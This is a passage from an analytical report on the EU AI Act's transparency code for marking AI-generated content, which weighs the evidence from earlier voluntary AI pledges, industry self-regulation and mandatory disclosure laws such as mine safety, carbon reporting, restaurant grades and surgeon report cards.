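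National authorities therefore oversee many small image apps, and they have been slow to start work. Poland's AI enforcement office opened on 28 October and was the first national office of its kind in the EU to be fully set up, according to a Chinese news report by 凤凰网, *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026). The office can inspect companies, order them to stop using a system and fine them.

### What the marking code asks for

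The Act requires marks that are "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as technically feasible, without naming a technique. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026), in *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, the marking code, conclude that in most cases no single technique yet meets all four requirements. Providers that sign therefore promise to put two marks on images, audio, video and documents such as PDFs:

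- **Signed metadata** is information stored in the file alongside the picture or sound. A digital signature reveals whether anyone has altered it, but removing it altogether is easy.
- **An invisible watermark** consists of tiny changes to the picture or sound itself. It is harder to remove, but only a matching detector can find it.

IPTC, a standards body for the news media, interprets the code's references to provenance standards for metadata as meaning C2PA, an industry standard for recording where a file came from.

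Plain text can't carry metadata, so it gets only a watermark. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026), Anthropic announced in August that future Claude models would watermark their text to comply with the Act. The watermark slightly influences which words the model chooses and adds no hidden characters.

In a simple version of this technique, a secret key marks half of the vocabulary as "favoured" at each step, and the model picks words from that half more often. Human writers, who don't know the key, pick favoured words about 50% of the time. Suppose the model picks them 65% of the time. A 40-token text would then contain 26 favoured words, and about one human text in 25 would contain at least that many by chance. A 200-token text would contain 130, and fewer than one human text in 50,000 would match that. The code exempts texts shorter than 200 tokens, roughly 150 words,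 because watermarks in them are too unreliable.

Critics argue that influencing a model's word choice must make its writing worse. Bontcheva replies that quality suffers only in very short texts. She helped write the code, so she isn't neutral, but the exemption does cover very short texts. Anthropic changed how its product works and cited the Act as the reason, which is better evidence of the law's influence than a new document would be.

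Signatories must also offer a free detector for their own marks, and open it to the public if the public may see the content. They may reserve text detectors for experts such as journalists and researchers, because a false result could mislead people. Marks should survive compression, cropping, screenshots, printing and scanning, as far as technically feasible. The code sets no limit on how often a mark may fail. Companies can test against their own benchmarks until recognised ones exist.

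At first, a person may have to try several companies' detectors one by one. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make this easier, for instance by building a shared detector or adding a public "signpost" to each file that shows which detector to use. 凤凰网 reported that common EU standards were still unfinished when the marking duty began to apply to older systems on 2 December.

In a separate section of the code, deployers promise to put an "AI" icon or an equivalent label on deepfakes, placed where people will notice it without clicking, and to begin audio deepfakes with a short spoken notice.

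### Who has signed

The first list of signatories, published as enforcement began, had more than 180 names. By 18 November the European Commission listed 266 organisations. Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, so 56 had signed both.

The total is weak evidence about the AI industry, because the deployers include Lufthansa, Bulgari, the National Bank of Romania and several Greek news sites. The providers include Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The list doesn't include Adobe, Alibaba, Amazon, Apple, Canva, DeepSeek, ElevenLabs, Midjourney, Runway, Stability AI, TikTok or xAI.

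As with the 2025 Code, companies that don't sign must show that their own methods are adequate. For marks and labels, the European Commission says they must convince each market surveillance authority separately, whereas a signatory can rely on the code throughout the EU. Signing is therefore most attractive to companies that build apps on someone else's model, because they may face authorities in several countries. Google and OpenAI gain less because the AI Office alone supervises most of their systems.

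Meta signed this code after refusing to sign the 2025 Code. *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Reinisch, 2026) presents the decision as a continuation of work on identifying and labelling AI content that the company announced in February 2024. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) similarly cites Google's existing watermark, SynthID, and its work on C2PA. Both companies have an interest in presenting themselves as early adopters, but research from before the duty applied supports the claim for Google's images.

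### Fifty image generators before the duty

Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, tested 50 popular image generators found through Google, Apple's App Store and Hugging Face. They made at least two images with each, usually one of "A PhD student" and one deepfake of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They searched the files for metadata and watermarks, and read each system's documentation and any public code.

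Nineteen systems, or 38%, used machine-readable marks, and five of those marked only some images. The results depended heavily on who made the system:

| Type of system | Tested | With some machine-readable mark |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own model in its own product | 10 | 8 |
| App using another company's model through an API | 15 | 6 |
| Open models hosted on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 |
| App that doesn't disclose whose model it uses | 15 | 3 |

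Twelve systems used metadata and eight used invisible watermarks. Only Google's Gemini used both, so by this count at most one of the 50 systems came close to the two marks that the code now requires. The true number could be somewhat higher, because the researchers would have missed any watermark that a company neither documented nor offered a detector for.

Visible labels were rarer. Four systems (8%) always added one to the saved image, and five more (10%) added one that users could avoid. Three of those five left the label out for paying customers.

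Rijsbosch and colleagues explain the pattern by the companies' incentives. Customers often want images with no sign of AI. But large developers also have reasons to mark their output, because new models can get worse when trained on AI-generated images, and a developer that runs a social network may face liability for harmful content. Small apps that mark their images risk displeasing customers without getting these benefits.

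Some companies that haven't signed the code still mark their images. Of the eight developers that marked images from their own products, only Google and OpenAI have signed. The other six include Adobe, Midjourney and xAI, whose images carried metadata more than a year before the law required it.

### One image, from generator to repost

Suppose an advertising agency makes a realistic picture of a real town square under water for an insurance campaign. The company that makes the agency's image generator has signed the code.

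| What happens | Signed metadata | Watermark | Visible label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The generator saves the image | Present | Present | None yet |
| The agency crops it, exports it from an editing program and adds a label | Lost if the program drops it | Should survive | Present |
| The agency posts it and the network compresses it | Often lost | Should survive | Present |
| A user takes a screenshot and cuts off the label | Lost | May survive | Lost |
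| The user reposts it as news of a real flood | Lost | May survive | Not required |

Metadata often disappears without anyone trying to deceive. Social networks tend to remove it automatically to save bandwidth and protect privacy, as Rijsbosch and colleagues note. A screenshot also removes it, and then only a watermark can identify the picture as AI-generated.

A resident who doubts the repost has to find the right detector, because another company's detector will find nothing in the picture even if the flood is fake. A forger would use an open model that adds no mark.

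The network is best placed to help, because it receives the agency's file before removing the metadata and could use it to label the content. The European Commission "strongly" encourages platforms to preserve marks but can't require them to do so under Article 50. The largest platforms may still have to act under the Digital Services Act.

China's labelling rules, in force since 1 September 2025, do place a duty on platforms. Generators must add hidden marks to a file's metadata and visible labels to content that could mislead people. Platforms must check uploads for the hidden marks and label files that have them. They must label an unmarked file as possibly AI-generated if the user says it is AI-generated, or as suspected if they detect other traces of AI. In the example, a Chinese network would have to check both the agency's post and the reposted screenshot. The screenshot would have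 lost its metadata, so checking it would depend on detecting other traces of AI.

### What a label does to a reader

Bontcheva and colleagues intend the label to tell people where content came from, not whether to trust it, but readers also take it as a sign of whether to trust the content. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (2024), Altay and Gilardi ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling a headline as AI-generated made people less likely to believe it or want to share it, whether it was true or false and whether a human or an AI had written it. The effect was about a third as large as the effect of labelling the headline "false".

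A label could therefore slow the spread of the fake flood, but it would also make people doubt an accurate AI-written weather warning. The experiments used headlines, so the effect may be different for realistic pictures. According to Uuk, Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge also points to evidence that engagement drops significantly once people know that media is AI-generated. This gives publishers that earn money from clicks a reason to leave the label off, or to have an editor review the text so that it doesn't need one.

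### Why outsiders can check a mark but not a safety test

An outsider can test an image generator with an account, a few prompts and software that reads marks. Rijsbosch and colleagues published their software. They generated the images themselves, so they knew that every one came from an AI. An unmarked image from the internet is much weaker evidence that a generator doesn't mark its images, because the image may have lost its mark since it was generated.

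A skipped safety test leaves no such trace in the product, so outsiders have nothing to examine.

This difference affects the chance of a fine. In the earlier example of a hasty risk assessment, that chance was 12.5%, partly because there was only a 50% chance that anyone would notice the breach. If outsiders are certain to notice a missing mark, the chance of a fine doubles to 25%, and the breach should also be easier to prove.

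Outside tests are less useful when a company marks its images badly than when it doesn't mark them at all. A researcher can take 100 screenshots and report that the watermark survived in 90, but neither the Act nor the code sets a required survival rate. Article 50 also has some conditions that are as hard to check as a safety process, such as whether an editor really reviewed an AI-written article.

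Repeating the 2025 test now that the grace period has ended would measure the law's effect fairly directly. Most of the large developers already marked their images, so any effect should be clearest among the other 40 systems, of which only 11 had a mark. The law may be hardest to enforce against the providers of these systems, since only three of the 40 systems that the researchers found through Google and the App Store came from a provider based in the EU.

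## What earlier voluntary codes and pledges achieved

Companies were signing voluntary codes long before the AI Act, and researchers have had time to check the results of several. AI developers made promises to the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Online platforms signed an EU code on disinformation, which is the closest legal precedent for the Code because it is also tied to a regulation with fines. Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's programme, is the furthest from AI but offers the best evidence, because chemical plants must report their toxic emissions whether or not their owners joined.

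### Promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect unreleased weights from theft, reward outsiders who report flaws, and mark AI-generated sound and images. They also promised to publish what their models can and can't do, study risks to society, and use AI to address problems such as cancer and climate change.

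The July text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company that stayed just behind the leaders had promised very little. The September text covered any model more powerful than the company's own best one.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turns the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies, using only what each had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their co-authors. Vague wording caused much of the disagreement, since it is hard to say what counts as "advancing privacy".

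The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, and Apple came last with 13%, or four points. The commitments also differed widely:

| Commitment | Average score | Companies scoring zero |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 92% | 1 |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 8 |
| Protecting model weights | 17% | 11 |

The 92% average overstates how well the companies did, because half of them made no sound or image models and had nothing to mark. The other half averaged 84%. The paper's 22.9% average for model weights can't be right. Eleven companies scored zero, so the average would be only 21% even if the other five had all matched the best score of 67%.

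These scores measure disclosure much better than conduct. A company that guards its weights well but says nothing about it gets the same zero as one that leaves them unprotected. Only the commitment on public reporting included a promise to publish, so a zero on any other commitment doesn't prove that a company broke it. A point is also weak evidence of good conduct. Meta earned its point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

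Companies seem to have published what was useful to them. All 16 described their models' capabilities, which helps sales. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, because they had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. Those agreements are the study's clearest sign that companies changed their procedures, though the two companies might have made them even without the commitments.

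Nobody scored the companies before July 2023 or compared them with similar companies that hadn't signed, so the scores can't show what the commitments changed. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, and the group that signed in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices were already closer to the commitments when it signed.

The White House set up no way to monitor the promises or tell the public whether companies kept them. Wang and colleagues consider this the main flaw, and suggest that companies publish a report six months after signing. The Code requires signatories to report, but mostly to the AI Office, so academics scoring them the same way would still depend on what the companies chose to publish.

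### The Seoul pledges

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. This promise was easier to check than most of the White House commitments because it had a deadline and anyone could look for the frameworks.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, counted at least 12 companies with frameworks by November 2025. The number had more than doubled that year, so only about five companies can have had one at the start of the year. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs in February, as the deadline arrived, which suggests that the pledge mattered. Drafts of the Code circulating in the same months also called for frameworks, so the pledge may not be the only reason.

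Several signatories probably still had no framework nine months after the deadline. Signatories had also pledged to define the point at which a risk becomes intolerable. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) found that seven of 13 developers disclosed such thresholds. Mistral and xAI, which had both signed in Seoul, did not.

A company can also weaken its framework after publishing it, as SaferAI's researchers found some had done by 2025. Krishan (2026) reports in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* that the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 safety index found companies reversing their positions on red lines and on military use. This is only weak evidence that companies broke the Seoul pledges, because the institute campaigns for stricter rules and the pledges didn't cover military use.

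There is some evidence that safety frameworks have changed companies' procedures. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind added stronger safeguards to new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon, according to Bengio and colleagues. But all three companies had published their first frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the best evidence that frameworks matter comes from companies that didn't need the summit's pledge to write one.

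### The EU code on disinformation

Online platforms and advertisers drew up the first EU Code of Practice on Disinformation in 2018 as pure self-regulation. When the Commission reviewed it two years later, it found that platforms applied the code unevenly and had no common indicators to measure its effect. A stronger version with 128 measures followed in 2022, according to Agence Europe. Large platforms had to report on their actions every six months, and each signatory could choose which measures to accept.

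In February 2025 the European Commission and the board of national regulators endorsed the code as a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks such as disinformation. Since 1 July 2025, auditors have been able to check platforms' commitments in the annual audit this law requires. The Commission says full adherence may count as an appropriate way to reduce risk. Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* explains that platforms that don't sign up have to show that their own measures work at least as well. AI developers that don't sign the AI Act's Code are in much the same position.

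X left the code in 2023 under its new owner, Elon Musk. The code set no penalty for leaving, but the Digital Services Act still applied to X.

The platforms that stayed made fewer promises. In January 2025, three weeks before the endorsement, the Commission published their updated lists of commitments. Democracy Reporting International's *Analysis of CoP Commitments* (2025) counted every measure that each service had accepted, so a company with several services can count the same measure more than once:

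| Company | Services | Commitments in 2022 | Commitments in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Bing, LinkedIn, Microsoft Advertising | 223 | 106 | −52% |
| TikTok | TikTok | 114 | 72 | −37% |
| Google | Search, YouTube, Google Advertising | 226 | 155 | −31% |
| Meta | Facebook, Instagram, Messenger, WhatsApp | 292 | 253 | −13% |
| Total | | 855 | 586 | −31% |

The number of commitments to support fact-checkers fell most, from 73 to 26. Commitments to help researchers fell from 82 to 39. Commitments about the code's public website, which are easy to keep, fell only from 154 to 139.

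The timing suggests that platforms gave up promises that auditors were about to check. But some withdrawals have a more innocent explanation. Google's advertising service and TikTok dropped 48 measures on political advertising between them because they no longer accept such advertising or never did. Democracy Reporting International replies that both services could still report how well they enforce their bans, and Tech Policy Press notes that this group and others have documented users getting around the bans.

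American politics may also have contributed to the cuts. On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it was moving away from fact-checkers, starting in the United States. Yet Meta cut its EU commitments least and kept most of those on fact-checking, though it warned that it might reconsider. If politics were the main cause, Meta would probably have cut more than Microsoft. TikTok kept some fact-checking measures only on condition that similar services did the same, so one company's withdrawal could lead to another's.

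The loss was probably smaller in practice than on paper. EFCSN's *The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025), a report by a network of European fact-checkers, found that some platforms were abandoning commitments they had ignored for years, and that platforms still didn't fully comply with those they kept. Fact-checkers have an interest here because platforms pay some of them, but the network criticised the platforms and still considered the code itself fit for purpose.

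EU DisinfoLab (2026), a non-profit that studies disinformation, is harsher. It argues that the code can do little when a platform reports selectively, and that nobody has defined success. Platforms count the posts they delete or label, but stopping ten harmful incidents is a poor result if there would otherwise have been a hundred. In their 2025 opinions, seven years after the first version of the code, the Commission and the board were still asking signatories to start using indicators of its impact, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Commission and EBDS endorse the integration of the Code of Practice* (2025).

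The code has therefore produced many reports and some procedural changes, such as regular task force meetings, but there is little evidence that it changed platforms' decisions. AI developers can't drop individual measures as platforms could, because they sign whole chapters of their Code. They could still refuse to sign an updated version or press for a weaker one.

### Responsible Care

In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Americans tended to blame the chemical industry as a whole for such disasters, and the share who viewed it favourably fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989, the industry's main trade association created Responsible Care and required every member to adopt it.

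The programme had more than 100 management practices, on matters such as emergency planning and pollution prevention, but it set no limits on pollution. Each company chose its own targets and sent the association an annual assessment of its own progress. A board member called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the programme, but it expelled none in the programme's first decade.

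In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox tested the programme with official emissions data from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with those expected for its size and line of business. Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members. One possible reason is that a company with a poor record could point to its membership after an accident as evidence that it hadn't been negligent.

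Members also cleaned up no faster than other companies. In the main analysis they improved more slowly, but the gap was not statistically significant after King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half during the period, so the programme might have looked successful to anyone who examined only its members.

In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger object that companies that join may differ from those that don't in ways these methods miss. They therefore looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant being studied. For example, if Dow Chemical joins because of local pressure over a plant in New Jersey, its plant in Louisiana also enters the programme, even though nothing has changed there.

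They still found no reduction in pollution relative to plant size. In some of their analyses, members' toxic air pollution rose by 7–9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. The version they published in 2013, which covered more plants, put the increase in toxic pollution at 15.9%. The size of the effect evidently depends on the method and sample, but none of these studies found that Responsible Care reduced pollution.

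However, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimate that participation prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. When they matched members to similar non-members instead, the reduction was less than a quarter as large. Even the lower estimate implies savings of $180 million a year.

A plausible explanation is that a company benefits from preventing explosions, while much of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people. By the same logic, the Code may do more to keep developers from losing control of their models than to keep others from misusing them.

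Responsible Care also helped protect the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that the harm one company's accident did to other companies increased after a major crisis and decreased once the programme existed. Companies may have earned some of that protection by having fewer accidents, but they got it without cutting pollution any faster.

Critics had long argued that the programme needed outside checks, and from 2005 members had to be certified by a third party. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) studied 1,136 plants and also found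 no significant effect on accidents.

These results suggest that auditing alone may not make a weak code effective. One likely reason is that the programme prescribed management practices rather than emission levels, so a plant could pass its audit without polluting less.

### Public scores without a promise

The Foundation Model Transparency Index puts pressure on AI developers without requiring them to sign anything. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators, on subjects such as training data, compute, safety tests and how people use its models. One of the researchers, Rishi Bommasani, also helped lead the drafting of the Code's transparency chapter.

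| Edition | Companies scored | Companies that submitted a report | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | None, as researchers collected public information | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 7 | 41 | 95 |

The rise in 2024 came partly from companies writing reports for the index and disclosing new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Some of these disclosures took little effort, such as explaining that the company didn't use human labour to create training data.

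The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret, because only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. The researchers also made the scoring stricter. A company used to earn a point for any clear description of what its model could do, but now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. The two averages therefore can't show how much less open the companies became.

Some companies became more secretive. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025, even though its total score was the third highest. Half as many companies submitted reports in 2025 as in 2024. Mistral's score fell by 37 points and Meta's by 29. Of the two, only Meta submitted a report in 2025.

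Wan and colleagues also see progress since Wang and colleagues' White House study. Eight of the 13 companies in the 2025 index disclosed how they protect model weights, whereas 11 of the 16 in the earlier study had disclosed nothing about this. Wan and colleagues credit the progress to the index, which led some companies to publish new information. But the two studies looked at mostly different companies. Of the 11 that had disclosed nothing, only IBM and Meta are in the 2025 index, so much of the apparent progress may come from the change of sample.

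IBM's score of 95 shows that companies can be far more open than most choose to be. IBM sells mainly to businesses, as do the two companies ranked behind it, and business customers have more use for details about a model than people chatting with an app. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but see little benefit in a high one.

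Companies that signed the EU's Code scored slightly higher than those that didn't. Signing is unlikely to be the reason, because companies and researchers prepared the reports in May and June 2025, before the final Code appeared. Companies that were already more open were probably more willing to sign.

### Monitoring, sanctions and poor performers

How much earlier voluntary codes and pledges achieved depended partly on whether anyone checked compliance, what a company risked by breaking its commitments, and whether poor performers could join to deflect criticism.

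| Case | Who checks | Penalty for breaking a promise | Who joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | Nobody officially | None | Mostly large AI companies, with the best scorers among the first |
| Seoul pledges | Nobody officially, but anyone can look for a framework | None | Leading developers, some of which already had frameworks |
| Disinformation code | The platforms themselves, and auditors since July 2025 | None under the code, but fines under the Digital Services Act | Most of the largest platforms, until X left |
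| Responsible Care | The companies themselves, and outside certifiers from 2005 | Expulsion, which the association didn't use in the first decade | Heavier polluters more often than others |
| AI Act's Code | The AI Office | None under the Code, but fines under the Act | Slightly more open companies, on the 2025 index |

The Code started with stronger monitoring than the other efforts did, because the AI Office receives signatories' documents and can investigate further. The White House had no such powers, and the chemical association relied on members to grade themselves. King and Lenox could compare the association's members with non-members because chemical plants had to publish their emissions every year. The Code's weakness is that outsiders can't make the same comparison, because AI developers publish no equivalent measure of how dangerous their models are.

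The Code is most like the disinformation code in its sanctions, because each is backed by a law with fines. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with self-regulation in the American nuclear industry, where the government regulator backed the industry's own institute. The institute twice passed its assessment of a plant to the regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. Joseph Rees, who studied the institute, called the regulator a "gorilla in the closet" and considered the system highly successful.

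King's later work fits this account. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from Tuck School of Business, he says that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, as well as on clear and impartial checks. The Code has the backing of a regulator, the AI Office, which has yet to show that it will act as the nuclear regulator did.

Heavy polluters may have joined Responsible Care to avoid scrutiny. Poorly performing AI developers have less reason to sign the Code for that purpose, because signing doesn't exempt them from any duty in the Act. xAI, which tied for last place in the 2025 index, didn't sign the transparency chapter. But if the AI Office checks only whether signatories follow the Code, a careless developer could still sign to avoid scrutiny.

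The Code also mostly tells companies how to manage risks and lets each one decide how much risk is acceptable. The chemical industry's program did the same, which may explain why certification failed there. An inspector could confirm that a developer had written its framework, run its tests and assigned responsibility to the right executives, and the model could still be as dangerous as before. To avoid this, the AI Office would have to challenge the limits developers set for themselves, as well as check whether they stay within them.

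## What other disclosure laws achieved

Companies can't opt out of a disclosure law as they can a voluntary code. These laws often cover some companies or regions and not others, so researchers can compare how the two groups changed. The results range from fewer injuries in mines to worse health for heart patients, and later research has undermined some of the best-known findings.

### Mine safety in financial reports

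American mines report injuries to a federal safety agency, which also cites mines that break the rules and publishes this information on its website. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, mainly a financial reform, required some mine owners to report the same information to investors. *Mine Safety Disclosure* (2011), a rule from the US securities regulator, the SEC, requires companies that file financial reports with it to include violations, legal actions and deaths at their mines. They must also file a separate notice when they receive certain serious orders.

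*The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared these companies' mines with mines whose owners don't file with the regulator. Citations fell by about 11% and injuries by about 13% relative to the other mines, according to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, a summary from the university where three of the researchers worked. Productivity also fell by 0.9%, which suggests the companies put real effort into safety.

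A mine could lower its injury figure by reporting fewer injuries, but inspectors issue the citations. Reported injuries and citations fell by similar amounts, so underreporting probably doesn't explain the whole drop in injuries.

The mine-safety data was already public, so the effect came from putting it where investors would see it. When a company reported an "imminent danger order" in a financial filing, mutual funds reduced their holdings more than twice as much as when the order appeared only on the safety agency's website. Training-data summaries are now in roughly the same position as the mining data before 2010, because anyone may read them but must first find them on each developer's website.

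### Carbon emissions that moved elsewhere

Since October 2013, British companies listed on major stock exchanges have had to state their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports, but the law didn't require them to emit less. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared 24 of these companies with about 100 listed companies elsewhere in the EU. The study used independently verified figures from the EU's carbon market and traced each factory's emissions to its owner.

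The British companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to the others, with no significant change in their gross margins. Downar and colleagues had estimated the cut at 14–18% in an earlier draft, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction. As with the mines, most of the underlying data was already public, but a reader would have had to add it up factory by factory.

The British law covers a company's own emissions and those from the energy it buys, but not those of its suppliers. *The Effect of Mandatory Carbon Disclosure Along Global Supply Chains* (Deng, Hung and Wang, 2024) compared 321 British companies with 522 from other European countries. It too found a fall in the emissions that companies had to report, but suppliers' estimated emissions rose by 4.3%, and the total hardly changed.

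A small percentage increase in suppliers' emissions can cancel a larger percentage cut in a company's own. Suppose a manufacturer emits 100,000 tonnes a year and its suppliers emit 200,000 tonnes on its behalf. If the manufacturer cuts its own emissions by 8%, it saves 8,000 tonnes, but a 4.3% rise in its suppliers' emissions adds 8,600 tonnes.

Supplier emissions are hard to estimate, and an earlier study of fewer British companies, by Jouvenot and Krueger, found no change in them. Deng and colleagues therefore also looked at the suppliers' own direct emissions. These rose at the British companies' foreign suppliers but fell at British suppliers, which also had to disclose their emissions. This makes it more likely that the companies had moved some of their pollution abroad.

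In the United States, plants that emit more than 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year must report their emissions. Yang, Muller and Liang found that emissions fell by more than 7% at large power plants but rose by at least 25% at some small plants exempt from the rule, according to NBER's *Emissions Disclosure Requirements Lower CO₂ Output* (2021). They found no reduction when they added up all of a company's plants. Companies that owned both kinds had shifted emissions to the plants that didn't have to report. Bauckloh, Klein and colleagues found that companies covered by the American rule reduced their emissions relative to the size of their business, but not their total emissions.

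An AI developer could likewise train a model with just under 10^25 operations to avoid the duties on systemic risk. This would be harder than moving emissions to an exempt power plant, because the Commission can still classify such a model as having systemic risk if it notices the model.

Publication itself may also change behaviour. Across American industrial plants more generally, emissions fell by 7.9% after the figures became public, apparently because plants could compare themselves with their peers. Measuring emissions without publishing them seems to have had no effect. This suggests that the AI Act's technical documentation may do little to change what developers do, since they write it for the AI Office and competitors never see it.

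### Restaurant grades and a salmonella outbreak

In November 1997 a television station in Los Angeles showed hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. Two months later, the county began giving restaurants a grade card after each hygiene inspection, and many cities made them display it in the window. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found three effects:

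- Hygiene scores rose by about 5%.
- Restaurants with an A earned 5% more than those with a B, whereas hygiene scores had made no difference to revenue before.
- The number of people in hospital with food poisoning fell by 20%, compared with the rest of California.

The hospital figures mattered most. Scores could have risen because inspectors became more generous, but generous inspectors wouldn't keep anyone out of hospital.

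The study became influential. The book *Full Disclosure* used Los Angeles as its model of a successful policy, and much later research builds on the book's account of how transparency works. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world introduced restaurant grades after the study appeared.

The hospital result didn't survive a closer look. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, collected data for many more years and found that one of California's largest salmonella outbreaks had hit the south of the state just before the grades arrived. The main cause appeared to be contamination at a single egg ranch. Cases then fell across the region, including in neighbouring Orange County, which had no restaurant grades:

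| Salmonella cases per 100,000 people | Los Angeles | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998, when grading began in Los Angeles | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues also applied the original method to the other southern counties, as if they too had introduced grades in 1998, and found the same apparent effect there.

In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that hospital cases in Los Angeles had fallen compared with central and northern California, but conceded that the difference from the rest of southern California wasn't significant. They suggested that the grades might also have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties. This is possible, since restaurant chains operate across county lines, but it doesn't explain why cases began to fall before 1998, or why they fell twice as fast in Orange County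 as in Los Angeles that year.

Ho and colleagues didn't re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, and nobody has overturned them. But without the hospital figures, it is harder to rule out that inspectors simply gave higher scores. *Fudging the Nudge*, Ho's earlier study of more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, had already concluded that New York's inspectors differed too much from one another for the city's grades to be reliable.

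The same mistake would be easy to make with the AI Act. The Commission gained its powers in the summer of 2026. If there are fewer incidents with AI agents in 2027 than there were that summer, the law will seem to have worked, even if developers only fixed the particular weaknesses that caused the earlier incidents.

### Surgeons who chose healthier patients

In December 1990, New York began publishing the death rates of heart-bypass patients by hospital, and later by surgeon. Pennsylvania followed in 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, so that surgeons who took difficult cases wouldn't look worse. But a surgeon who examines a patient usually knows more about the patient's condition than the state's database records.

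Suppose a surgeon operates on 80 fairly healthy patients, each with a 2% risk of dying, and 20 very sick ones, each with a 10% risk. She can expect 3.6 deaths. If she replaces ten of the sick patients with healthy ones, she can expect 2.8. Her death rate falls by more than a fifth, though she operates no better. If the database misses part of the difference in risk between the two groups, her published risk-adjusted rate falls too.

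Early studies found that deaths after bypass surgery had fallen sharply in New York, but they counted only patients who had the operation. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2002) therefore looked at all elderly patients admitted with a heart attack, whom hospitals can't easily turn away, whether or not they had surgery. It compared New York and Pennsylvania with the other states between 1987 and 1994, using patients' hospital costs in the year before admission to measure how ill they were.

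By this measure, bypass patients in the two states became 2–5% healthier relative to those elsewhere, while heart attack patients didn't. More heart attack patients had bypass surgery, but all the increase was among the healthier ones, who gained no clear health benefit from the extra operations. Sicker patients returned to hospital with heart failure more often. In a survey of cardiac surgeons, 63% said they had accepted only healthier candidates because of the report cards.

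One clear benefit of the report cards was that more of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped to treat them. Dranove and colleagues still concluded that patients were worse off overall, at least in the short run. Their data ends in 1994, so it can't show whether surgeons improved later.

AI developers also choose what they expose to scrutiny. A developer could release only its less dangerous models and keep the most dangerous one for its own use. Its released models would look safer every year while the risk from the unreleased one grew. To account for that risk, a study of the Act would have to cover everything a developer builds, as Dranove and colleagues covered every heart attack patient, but outsiders have no complete list of what developers build.

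### Toxic releases that plants estimate themselves

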